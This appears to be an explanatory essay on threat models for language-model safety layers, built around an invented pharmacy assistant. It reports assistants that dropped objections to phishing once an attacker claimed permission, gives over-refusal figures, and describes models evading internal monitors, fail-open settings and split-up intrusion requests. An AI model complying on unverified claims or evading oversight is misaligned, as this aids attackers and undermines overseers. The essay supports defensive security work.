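# Threat models for language-model safety layers: who attacks, and what each defence can guarantee

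## What a safety layer is and what a threat model says about it

A safety layer is the set of protections around a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting how a passage continues) that control which requests the model may answer, which answers may reach the user and which actions the model may take. Developers build some of these protections into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers that score text for harmful content, checks on the software tools a model may use, and systems that monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Large deployments combine them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection of abuse, and monitors that can stop a task while it runs.

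Products built on the same model need different rules. A tutor for children and a tool for analysing malware cannot block the same things, so operators store the rules outside the model. The stored rules for one product or customer make up its rule profile: the written policy, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's text), the blocked categories, the thresholds and the tool permissions. Vendors use their own terms, such as Microsoft's "guardrail", which is a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk to detect, the points at which to check for it and the response if it is found.

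A threat model is a statement of who may attack such a system, with what goal, knowledge, access and resources, and what the defender assumes the attacker cannot reach. It matters for a safety layer because every part of the layer depends on something that somebody could change. For example, a classifier's strictness depends on its threshold, which is a number in a file that some staff can edit.

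### One request, from question to log

The following case is invented. A hospital pharmacy runs an assistant on its website and on a screen at the counter, where anyone can ask about medicines and about what the pharmacy has in stock. The hospital rents the model from a cloud company. Its rule profile holds these settings:

| Setting | Value in the invented profile | Which part reads it |
|---|---|---|
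| Blocked categories | methods of self-harm; making controlled drugs; patients' records | input and output classifiers |
| Thresholds | block a request at a score of 0.7, an answer at 0.5 | input and output classifiers |
| System prompt | discuss medicines and stock only; refer questions about doses to a pharmacist | the model |
| Permitted tool | look up stock | tool-permission check |
| Forbidden tool | place orders | tool-permission check |
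| Editors | the chief pharmacist and the system administrator | the settings console |

A visitor asks whether the pharmacy has a certain antibiotic. The question goes first to the input classifier, which scores it for each blocked category. The software then compares each score with a threshold in the profile to decide whether to block the question. The self-harm threshold is lower for answers than for requests, so a score of 0.6 would block an answer but not a request. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now offers scoring without the decision. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that returns numbers for severity and confidence, and the customer's own code then blocks, passes, retries or logs. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the older arrangement, in which the service also makes the decision. If it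 detects blocked content, it returns a message that the customer has configured and discards the model's output.

The antibiotic question scores near zero and reaches the model. At this stage the hospital's profile applies as text, because the software puts the system prompt before the visitor's words and sends both to the model. The trained refusals do not depend on the profile, since the developer fixed them beforehand. They can still vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a refusal boundary in GPT-6 Astra that becomes stricter for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Rules supplied as text can be lost when the software assembles the prompt. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), a study of agents (models that act through tools over many steps), checks whether each rule has gone missing, lost force or become attached to the wrong person or object after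 assembly. It recommends that a system stop when its rules no longer fit, rather than run the model with only some of them.

The model has no direct access to stock levels, so it proposes a call to the stock tool. The permission check, which is ordinary software outside the model, allows the call because the tool is on the permitted list. If the model had proposed an order, the check would have refused it regardless of the conversation. A tool's reply may itself contain harmful or planted text, so for agents, Microsoft's service can scan the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the output. It scans only the points listed in the profile. An agent's profile fully replaces the underlying model's profile, so if the agent's profile has no control on tool calls, the service doesn't scan them, however strict the model's profile is.

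The output classifier then scores the draft answer against the lower threshold. If the draft is flagged, Amazon's service replaces it with the blocking message or masks the sensitive part. Finally, the system logs the scores, the decisions and the tool call.

Two less conspicuous settings can make all of this ineffective. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode, in which a check reports what it finds but takes no action. This mode is meant for testing, and a profile left in it blocks nothing. The other setting determines what happens when Amazon's classifier fails or does not respond within a time limit. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications, lets customers choose both the limit (five seconds by default) and the outcome. The request is rejected by default, but goes through unchecked if the customer switches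 on "fail open". The pharmacy's list of blocked categories does not show how either setting is configured.

### The path by which staff change the rules

The visitor's question passed through every part of the system except the settings console, which belongs to a separate path that staff use to change rules, models and settings. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* takes its names for the two paths from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. In the pharmacy, questions and answers travel on the data plane, and an edit to a threshold travels on the control plane.

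Cloud companies let customers guard the two separately. AWS's *Permissions for using cross-Region inference with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists five permitted actions for people who manage a guardrail, including creating, updating and deleting it, but only one for software that applies a guardrail to a request. If the pharmacy's website is given only that one action, which is all it needs, an intruder who took over the website would have no permission to edit the profile. Microsoft also lets administrators require minimum controls for all model deployments in a subscription. These measures are worth the trouble because an altered profile affects every later request, whereas a successful trick on the data plane yields one bad answer.

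AWS shares the control plane with the hospital's two editors. It periodically and automatically updates the models behind its filters, and it advises customers to keep testing. A filter's behaviour can therefore change even if the profile stays as the chief pharmacist left it.

How well the two paths stay separate depends on how the rules reach the component that makes the decision. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents in which one model turns the user's instructions into a fixed policy, and the engine then checks each tool call against it. Text that an attacker plants in a web page or email can become an input to a check, as when the engine compares a payment with an earlier transaction record, but it cannot change the criteria. The pharmacy's tool list is likewise out of an attacker's reach. Its system prompt lacks this protection because it reaches the model in the same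 stream of text as the visitor's question, and nothing outside the model gives the operator's words priority over the visitor's.

### What a threat model has to state

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It specifies the conditions under which the defence is meant to be secure and the guarantees the defence gives. Their subject was adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system err, and they asked for threat models to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a safety layer, it helps to divide capabilities into access and resources, and to add a list of trusted parts.

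The goal is what the attacker would count as success. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "misuse" for deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. OpenAI also plans for the danger that the model itself takes unauthorized actions with no malicious user present. A classifier that detects ill-intentioned requests does not address this danger, but the pharmacy's permission check does, because it blocks an unauthorized order whether the user or the model initiated it.

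Knowledge and access are separate, since an attacker may know exactly how a classifier works but be able to interact with it only by typing. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) arrange attacks by the access they need. These range from attacks through an application's text box, which is open to anyone, to attacks on the training data and procedure, where they expect the attacker to be an insider or a state-level actor. An attacker's resources are time, money, skill and computing power.

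The trusted parts are whatever the defender assumes the attacker cannot corrupt. *Sapien* assumes that an attacker can take over the agent's model completely, even by modifying its weights (the numbers that training produces), but it trusts the model that writes the policy and assumes that tools behave as documented. The *Threat Model* for llmshieldr, a small guardrail package for the programming language R, lists the policy configuration and the audit logs among the things that need protection, and it excludes compromised model providers, dependencies and infrastructure.

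For the pharmacy, four adversaries cover most of the range, though published scales grade attackers more finely:

- A curious visitor, the casual adversary, wants to see whether the assistant will say something it should not. She types a few plain requests, perhaps a prompt copied from a forum, and gives up within minutes.
- A person who scripts known methods, the skilled adversary, has the same text box and a free weekend. He wants answers in a blocked category and adapts what others have published.
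- A funded team, the expert adversary, wants the assistant to order controlled drugs. It can spend months, develop new methods and build its own copy of the system to practise on.
- The administrator, the insider, is one of the two people who may edit the profile. He needs no skill with prompts, since he can raise a threshold or move the ordering tool to the permitted list. Anyone who steals his password is an insider too.

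As these four cases show, the word "secure" is too vague on its own. The claim that the assistant never gives a blocked answer may well be true if it covers only visitors with ten minutes to spare, but it is false if it includes the administrator, who can stop the classifiers from blocking. Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

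Testing on ordinary traffic doesn't show how well a safety layer will withstand an attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Testing on known attacks gives better evidence, but only about an adversary who uses attacks like those. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This large gain is relevant to the scripter, but it is much weaker evidence of how Astra would perform against a team that studies it for a month and writes new attacks.

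### Why the defender should assume that the design is known

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. Their practical reason is that attacks built for older defences often fail against a new one only because nobody has adjusted them. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is one designed or adjusted for the particular defence.

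Carlini and colleagues say a defender may keep something secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. The administrator's password meets both conditions, but the pharmacy's system prompt fails the second. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise treating prompts as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage".

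Not every defence paper follows the principle. *SRD-GUARD* (2026), which describes a filter that rewrites and scores prompts before they reach the model, assumes an attacker who works only through the public interface and has no access to the safety mechanisms. That limit on access is realistic, since the pharmacy's visitors have no more. If the paper also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the filter, its results cover only the visitor and perhaps the scripter. Carlini and colleagues call resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum".

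At the opposite extreme, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) favours white-box tests, in which the attacker has full knowledge of, and access to, the model and its defences, because the strongest attacks measure a defence most accurately. This overstates what an outsider can do to a rented model behind a website. A sensible middle course for the pharmacy is to assume that the funded team knows the full design, and to list as a separate assumption, which could fail, that the team has neither the weights nor an editor's password.

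### What a defence can guarantee

Once a threat model specifies the adversary, a defence can offer one of three kinds of guarantee: that a property holds under stated assumptions, that breaking the defence takes a measured amount of effort, or that an attack has some chance of being detected.

An enforced property holds for every request as long as its assumptions hold. In the pharmacy, no text that anyone types can place an order, provided that every tool call goes through the permission check, that the model has no other route to the ordering system, and that nobody has altered the tool list. The visitor and the funded team face the same barrier, because clever wording does not affect it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that checks the actions of many agents at one enforcement point, and it limits its guarantee in the same way, since actions that bypass the instrumented software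 are not checked. Enforcement also does not suit every property. Software can compare a tool's name with a list, but no such comparison can separate a harmful explanation of a drug's effects from a useful one.

For judgements of that sort, the best available guarantee is usually a measurement of how much time or money testers with stated access spent before they broke the defence. This figure is an upper limit on the effort required, since the next team may find an easier way. It also has to be large compared with what the adversary can spend. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-examined published defences against adversarial examples, argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A defence that takes forty hours to break would keep out the pharmacy's visitor and perhaps the scripter, but would hardly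 delay the funded team. If that team then published its method, the visitor would only need to copy it.

A guaranteed chance of detection applies to what happens after an attempt. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a weak monitor with *p* = 0.02 has an 87% chance of catching someone who tries a hundred times. The scripter, who works by repetition, is vulnerable to this kind of detection. The funded team can rehearse on its own copy and send a single request, and the independence assumption fails if the team has found wording that the monitor always misses. OpenAI runs monitors on all tool use by the deployed Astra, and reports that the model sometimes succeeded in tests where it was instructed to evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Detection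 also requires a record and someone to act on it. If the pharmacy's administrator can delete the log, the chance of catching him may be close to zero.

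## How the levels of adversary are defined

The pharmacy's visitor, scripter, funded team and administrator are rough types. "Skilled" could describe a patient student or a professional intruder, and a defence that stops one may not stop the other. Security engineers defined such words precisely long before language models existed, because buyers of smartcards and factory control systems want to know which attackers a product will keep out. AI researchers have borrowed from the engineers' scales and, in 2026, added several new ones.

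### Points for an attack

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is the evaluators' handbook for an international standard on the security of computer products. Evaluators first grade the attack, then the attacker. To grade the attack, they estimate the effort needed to create it and show that it works on the product. This effort is the attack potential, which the handbook describes as a function of expertise, resources and motivation.

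EURO-MILS, a project that adapted the method to one class of secure systems, bases the estimate on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how long the attacker has access to the product) and equipment. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published for certification by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still uses all five and adds access to samples of the device. Each factor is given points, and the total places the attack in one of five bands: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High.

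A certificate's guarantee depends on the band of attacker the product was tested against. A product that passes the most demanding vulnerability test resists attackers up to High, though its evaluators may know of weaknesses that only an attacker beyond High could exploit. A product that passes the middle test resists attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, so it may have known weaknesses that a Moderate attacker could exploit.

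Common Criteria distinguishes three meanings of motivation: how likely an attack is, how much the attacker values the asset, and how much skill and money the attacker is willing to commit. According to the handbook, it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the two extremes. The points therefore measure what an attack requires, not whether anyone will attempt it. The handbook also states that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology.

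Suppose two of the pharmacy's adversaries both want to make the assistant order controlled drugs. The funded team works from outside, with several specialists spending seven months looking for a flaw in the permission check, using public documentation and the public website. The administrator moves the ordering tool to the permitted list and asks the assistant to place the order. The point ranges below come from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips and devices. Both adversaries use ordinary computers, so the sum leaves out equipment.

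| Factor | Range of points | Funded team | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 12 |

A higher total means a more demanding attack, so the administrator's 12 should worry the hospital more than the team's 27. Even 12 overstates how demanding the attack is for him. Eleven of those points are for knowing settings that only two people can edit, which the table counts because an outsider would have to obtain that knowledge. The administrator learned it at work, so his attack scores 1 without those points.

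If an outsider attempts the same edit and reaching the settings console counts as difficult, the window of opportunity adds 10 points, which raises the total to 22 before counting any extra time or skill needed to get there. Access therefore affects the total only by adding points for attackers who don't already have it. If evaluators assumed that editors were honest, they would leave out the administrator's column, and the pharmacy would appear to be as strong as the team's 27 suggests.

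### Levels for factories and for stolen weights

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines its security levels by the protection provided and describes the attacker only briefly. Level 1 protects against casual or coincidental violation. Level 2 protects against intentional violation by simple means, where the attacker has low resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against sophisticated means, where the attacker has moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial control systems. Level 4 covers the same means and skills, but the attacker has extended resources and high motivation.

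The word "coincidental" covers people who mean no harm, such as a pharmacist who pastes a patient's record into the wrong window. This is useful for a safety layer because accidents happen more often than attacks. The scale is less helpful when an attacker's attributes do not rise together. Someone with specialist skills, no money and a strong grudge fits none of the four descriptions. The descriptions also leave out what the attacker can already access.

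In 2024 RAND, a US policy research organisation, defined five operational capacity categories for attackers who want to steal a model's weights. OC1 covers amateur attempts, OC2 professional opportunistic efforts, OC3 cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, OC4 standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 those institutions' top-priority operations. An OC2 operation, for example, involves one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. RAND also pairs each category with a security level for defenders.

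RAND combines funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target organisation into a single scale, in which each category includes every capacity of the categories below it. It uses one scale because companies and governments want to tighten security in steps as models become more capable, which requires ranking attackers. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification and advises readers to choose the category that best fits the operation they fear.

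The drawback of the simplification is clear at OC3, which contains hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. When RAND scored the feasibility of 38 kinds of attack, it represented each category by whichever member could best carry out the attack being scored. The OC3 attacker in the scores therefore has an employee's pass for one attack and a crime syndicate's tools for another, though no single person need have both. This is prudent for a company deciding how much security to buy, but misleading for the pharmacy, because an administrator who has never written code would share a level with a crime syndicate.

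### Schemes made for AI systems

AI developers have mostly not used a scale to define attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers, covering cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Magic, a small developer, was unusually exact about cyber attacks, describing the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either domain. If two companies test against different attackers without saying so, nobody can compare their results.

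Zhang replaces the single level with six attributes, divided into 29 tiers. The taxonomy is for developers who publicly release a model's weights, since they cannot withdraw the model once people have copied it.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | types prompts; runs own copy of a model; builds tools around models; changes weights; extends what the field can do |
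| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | none; knows the concepts; some specific expertise; works and troubleshoots alone; mastery |
| Organizational capacity (C1–C5) | one to four people; small informal group; group with defined roles; central command; lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large sustained facilities |
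| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

An attacker's profile is one tier from each row, which allows 12,500 combinations. Some tier boundaries are based on records of real attacks. For instance, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than the F2 ceiling of $50,000. The time tiers have a weaker basis because they combine how long terrorists in the United States planned with how long intruders stayed inside computer networks before detection, and Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

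The profiles are meant to show that an adversary can be strong in some respects and weak in others. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who has a university laboratory, months of patience and almost no money. The other is a criminal group of five with more money and technical skill but less knowledge of its targets. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide that the researcher needs help with planning, while the group needs factual information.

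Assigning the tiers still takes judgement, as the examples show. The researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits S1, but the profile lists S2. The criminals rent their infrastructure, which makes it I2 under the taxonomy's distinction between owned and borrowed facilities, but their profile lists I3. If the taxonomy's designer can be off by one tier, two companies filling in the matrix separately will probably differ by at least as much.

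An "insider position" appears in the matrix only as an example under I2, beside university laboratories and regulated materials. This makes sense for openly released weights, because everyone can have them and an insider gains little extra access. But when the matrix is applied to the pharmacy, the administrator ranks at or near the bottom of almost every row. Only his I2 level reflects what makes him dangerous, and any student with a laboratory key has the same level.

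Natanzi and Tang come from the opposite direction and sort attackers by what they can touch. Their survey lists seven attacker models:

- a black-box prompt user, who sends prompts and sees the answers;
- an adaptive query adversary, who sends many queries and learns from the responses;
- an external-content adversary, who controls web pages, emails or files that the system may later read;
- a corpus or data adversary, who influences training or evaluation data;
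- a fine-tuning adversary, who supplies further training data or model updates;
- a supply-chain adversary, who tampers with model files, software packages or plug-ins;
- an insider or operator, with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings.

The pharmacy's administrator now has a separate category, whose typical attacks include "unsafe policy changes". However, the categories hardly distinguish attackers by skill anymore. The curious visitor and the funded team both count as black-box prompt users until the team starts sending queries in bulk.

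*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies adversaries on a grid of three capability tiers and four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer or integrator who serves it, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes it (trains it further) or builds software around it. Ansari's earlier work on controls built into hardware used capability alone. Ansari added roles because different parties train, serve and use a model once it is deployed. A user can spread queries over many false identities, a deployer can lie about which model it is running, and a fine-tuner can undo the developer's safety training. A scale of capability alone would not distinguish these threats. Ansari then uses the grid to rate twenty ways of governing deployed models.

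Ansari's roles are close to what a safety layer needs, but they assume a different defender. In *Beyond Training* the defender is in effect a regulator, and a hostile deployer is a company that deceives it. In the pharmacy, the hospital is both the deployer and the defender, and the threat is one employee who betrays it. The grid has no separate cell for an employee who acts against the deployer.

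The table below matches the six schemes to the four adversaries. The matches are approximate, and in most rows the weakest one is in the insider column.

| Scheme | Casual | Skilled | Expert | Insider | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Basic | Enhanced-Basic or Moderate | High or Beyond High | no band | Bands grade attacks, so an insider's easy attack scores low |
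| IEC 62443 | level 1 | level 2, sometimes 3 | levels 3 and 4 | no level | Level 1 also covers accidents; access is not a criterion |
| RAND | OC1 at most | OC2 | OC3 to OC5 | OC3 | Insiders share a level with crime syndicates; pasting a copied prompt is far short of attempted theft |
| Zhang | S1, T1 | S2–S3, T1–T2 | S4–S5, T3–T5 | part of I2 | Real profiles are uneven, so one person can fall in several columns |
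| Natanzi and Tang | black-box prompt user | adaptive query adversary | no entry | insider or operator | An expert can appear under any entry; data and supply-chain adversaries may be inside or outside |
| Ansari | low-capability user | medium-capability user | high-capability user | nearest: developer or deployer | A role may describe a whole organisation; a fine-tuner of public weights has no privileged access |

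### Skill and access are separate axes

The insider column is a problem because "insider" describes what an adversary can access, whereas "casual", "skilled" and "expert" describe what an adversary knows and can spend.

An adversary can be written as a pair (*s*, *A*), where *s* is the level of skill and resources and *A* is the set of parts of the system within reach. One adversary is sure to be at least as dangerous as another only if its *s* is at least as high and its *A* includes everything in the other's *A*. The pharmacy's visitor, scripter and funded team all have the same *A*, the text box, so they can be ranked by *s* alone. The administrator's *A* also contains the rule profile, but his *s* is lower than the team's, so neither is sure to be at least as dangerous as the other. Ranking them on a single scale requires an assumption about whether *s* or *A* matters more.

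Which adversary is more dangerous depends on the goal. The unskilled administrator has a large advantage over the expert team in ordering controlled drugs from this hospital, as the scores of 12 and 27 suggest. He has no advantage in finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that gets a model to answer most prohibited requests in a domain), because he learns nothing about the model by editing one hospital's settings. A jailbreak found by the team might work on every product that uses the model.

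Kinds of access also can't be ranked on a single scale. An engineer at the cloud company may be able to change the model behind a filter but not read the hospital's logs, and the reverse may be true of the administrator. Verma and colleagues name human annotators, who label or rate training examples, as a possible route for corrupting the data. An annotator may have no other access. The term "insider" is therefore of little use unless the threat model specifies what the person can access.

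RAND's single scale can still be defended, because powerful attackers can acquire access. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. If a state can have an insider whenever it wants one, little is lost by counting insider access among the capacities of every higher category. This is reasonable for a frontier developer that expects to face states, but it works less well at the lower levels, where a person with few resources might have access anyway. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused the five categories to study how the techniques behind AI models leak. The participants consulted for the study rated routes that depend on people, including careless staff and weak procedures, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. These ratings are expert judgements about leaked research, not counts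 of attacks on safety layers, but they do suggest that an attacker's low capability is poor evidence that the attacker lacks access.

Keeping the axes separate also makes it possible to track an attacker who moves along one of them. Natanzi and Tang describe someone who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access. The attacker's skill does not change, but the set *A* grows, so a defence's guarantee that assumed the original *A* no longer holds.

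### Why a level does not stay fixed

Attackers can also get skill from others. Experts package what they know so that a buyer or reader can use it without understanding it. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives full remote control of a device. An attacker without the specialist skill to build the cable can buy one and use it with brief access to someone's desk.

Smartcard evaluators use points to score the effort an attack takes, including time and expertise. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) separates identifying an attack from exploiting it, and mentions the case of a script published on the Internet. In the ranges GlobalPlatform gives for smartcards, identifying an attack scores up to 6 points for time and 7 for expertise. A layman who exploits the attack in less than a day scores 3 for time and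 0 for expertise.

Suppose the pharmacy's funded team needs more than four months and several experts to find a jailbreak, and then posts it on a forum. If we count only time, expertise and knowledge, and treat all the knowledge as public, the discovery scores 13 and the visitor's use of it scores 3. The Joint Interpretation Library adds the two phases because together they make up the complete attack, so the official score would be 16. That score fairly describes the difficulty before anyone has found the method, but after the forum post the difficulty for the visitor is 3. The numbers were set for chips and only illustrate the chatbot case, but the drop would occur on any scale that counts the effort of discovery.

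Smartcard evaluators could tolerate adding the phases because breaking one card often leaves the others intact. GlobalPlatform contrasts smartcards with connected devices, where remote attacks matter much more than physical ones and an attack that scales is "catastrophic". A rented model is more like a connected device, since one wording of an attack may work for every customer at once. But the provider can patch the model quickly, whereas a smartcard's maker often can't update the card at all.

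Large organisations also distort the levels by reusing attacks. A common way to rate an attack is by its development cost, for example $500,000 for a way to take over a web browser. RAND warns that states stockpile such methods and use them repeatedly, so a defence that takes $500,000 to break may cost a state a small fraction of that sum if it already has the tool.

AI models now supply some of the missing skill. Zhang reports a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to several AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as those with only an internet search. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer systems have since overtaken, so the figure may understate the help now available. However, it measures accuracy in answering questions, not the ability to build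 a working weapon or successfully attack a safety layer.

An attacker with a larger budget can also buy more capable AI assistance without becoming more skilled. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs more. This makes two of Zhang's rows less distinct, since more financial capacity can have the effect of more technical sophistication. Zhang also expects AI to shorten attacks, so he divides the first week of the time scale into two tiers.

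For the pharmacy, the scripter's level is the least certain. He still has a free weekend of time and access through a text box, but a model that writes and revises his scripts could let him try attacks that only a specialist would have tried a few years ago. A test result against "skilled" adversaries therefore needs a date and a list of the testers' tools.

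## Trained refusals and instructions in the prompt

The pharmacy's assistant will not explain how to make a controlled drug, because the model's developer trained it to refuse. It will not recommend a dose, because the hospital instructed it in the system prompt to refer such questions to a pharmacist. In both cases the refusal depends on the model, which is also the part of the system that the visitor, the scripter and the funded team can talk to.

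### How developers train refusal

A model that has only learned to continue text doesn't refuse requests consistently, so developers teach it to refuse in two later stages of training. First, they show the model sample requests paired with the answers they want, some of which are refusals, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Then the model writes its own answers to many more requests, people or another model score them against a written policy, and the developers adjust the weights to favour high-scoring answers. Both stages change the probabilities of answers rather than storing a rule that software could look up, so the model refuses very reliably when a request resembles those in its training and less predictably when it doesn't.

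Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic's test report for the model) describes a test in which the model had to run a simulated social media influence campaign lasting several weeks. A version with reduced refusal training had median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the test's two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part. Because the ability remains, someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by further training.

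Refusal training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic tested its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards that a deployed product may have. Opus 5 refused 89% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the permitted ones. The smaller Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests but helped with only 91.6% of the permitted ones. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but turned away more legitimate ones. A pharmacy can't simply choose the strictest model, because its pharmacists have good reasons to ask about overdoses.

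### How models learn to rank instructions

The rules in a system prompt are written in ordinary sentences, and the visitor's message may contradict them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares this to an operating system in which every program runs in kernel mode, where code may do anything. Its remedy was to train models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. In a typical ranking, the model company's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's requests. Text returned by a tool ranks last, and the model should treat it as information, not orders. The hospital is the developer here, so its rule about doses should prevail over a visitor who insists on a number.

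Model companies deliberately train for this ranking because, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), constraints in a prompt are "neither stable nor guaranteed" against hostile text. Ordinary training data also reinforce the ranking, since the text that comes after a system prompt is nearly always consistent with its instructions.

Operating systems rely on the processor to check a program's privileges before running a protected instruction, and nothing written in the program can alter that check. A language model has no such check, because it receives instructions of every level as one sequence of text, with markers to show which is which. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a number to each instruction, so that one marked 82 should override one marked 61. Only the order of the numbers should matter, but current models were also sensitive to the exact values,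 which code comparing the two numbers would not be.

The ranking also depends on correct labels. If the hospital's software copied suppliers' stock notes into the system prompt, the model would treat those notes as the hospital's instructions, and its training to prioritise such instructions would help whoever wrote the notes.

### What attackers' logs show

In August 2026 Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, published a study of prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools leave on the computers where they run. The logs came from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't state its size. It recovered long conversations from some attackers and only standing instructions and the finished tools from others.

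Talos found that attackers usually claimed to be allowed to do the work, or to own the equipment, and the model complied. It found no elaborate tricks. In one case an assistant objected that a bulk-mail campaign was "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. The operator replied that the recipients were his own former users. The assistant dropped its objection and even offered an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted his claim.

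Models did sometimes refuse. One rejected an operator's request to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, though in other sessions he got help with attacks by claiming that a site was his. Another attacker, after repeated refusals, switched to a model that did the work without refusing.

The attackers' own skill limited them more than the refusals did. A novice who knew little programming used an assistant to obtain software for flooding websites with traffic, and seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The assistant began to object only after it had provided the basic tool, and the novice then struggled to get faults fixed. Advanced users built Hephaestus, a framework of more than a dozen specialised agents that carried out intrusions without supervision, mainly in Southeast Asia. Its designers divided the work so that no single request looked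 like an attack, and Talos found little or no sign of resistance from the models.

These findings have a selection bias. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. The sample therefore largely excludes careful attackers, who may use the sophisticated methods that Talos did not see. It probably also excludes people who asked once, were refused and gave up, since they would have built nothing for Talos to find. The study is good evidence that a bare claim of permission often works, but we can't use it to estimate what share of malicious requests models refuse.

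It is also compatible with Anthropic's 89%. The malicious requests in that test broke Anthropic's usage policy, whereas testing a website for weaknesses was on the permitted list. An attacker who claims to own the website makes his request look like the permitted kind, which Opus 5 is meant to help with. An honest security tester might type the same words. Nick Biasini of Talos similarly told Axios that the models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

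### What public competitions measured

Competitions record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can supply the rates missing from the logs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a contest that the security firm Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. The organisers hid the models' names. Automated judges scored the entries, and human experts heard appeals.

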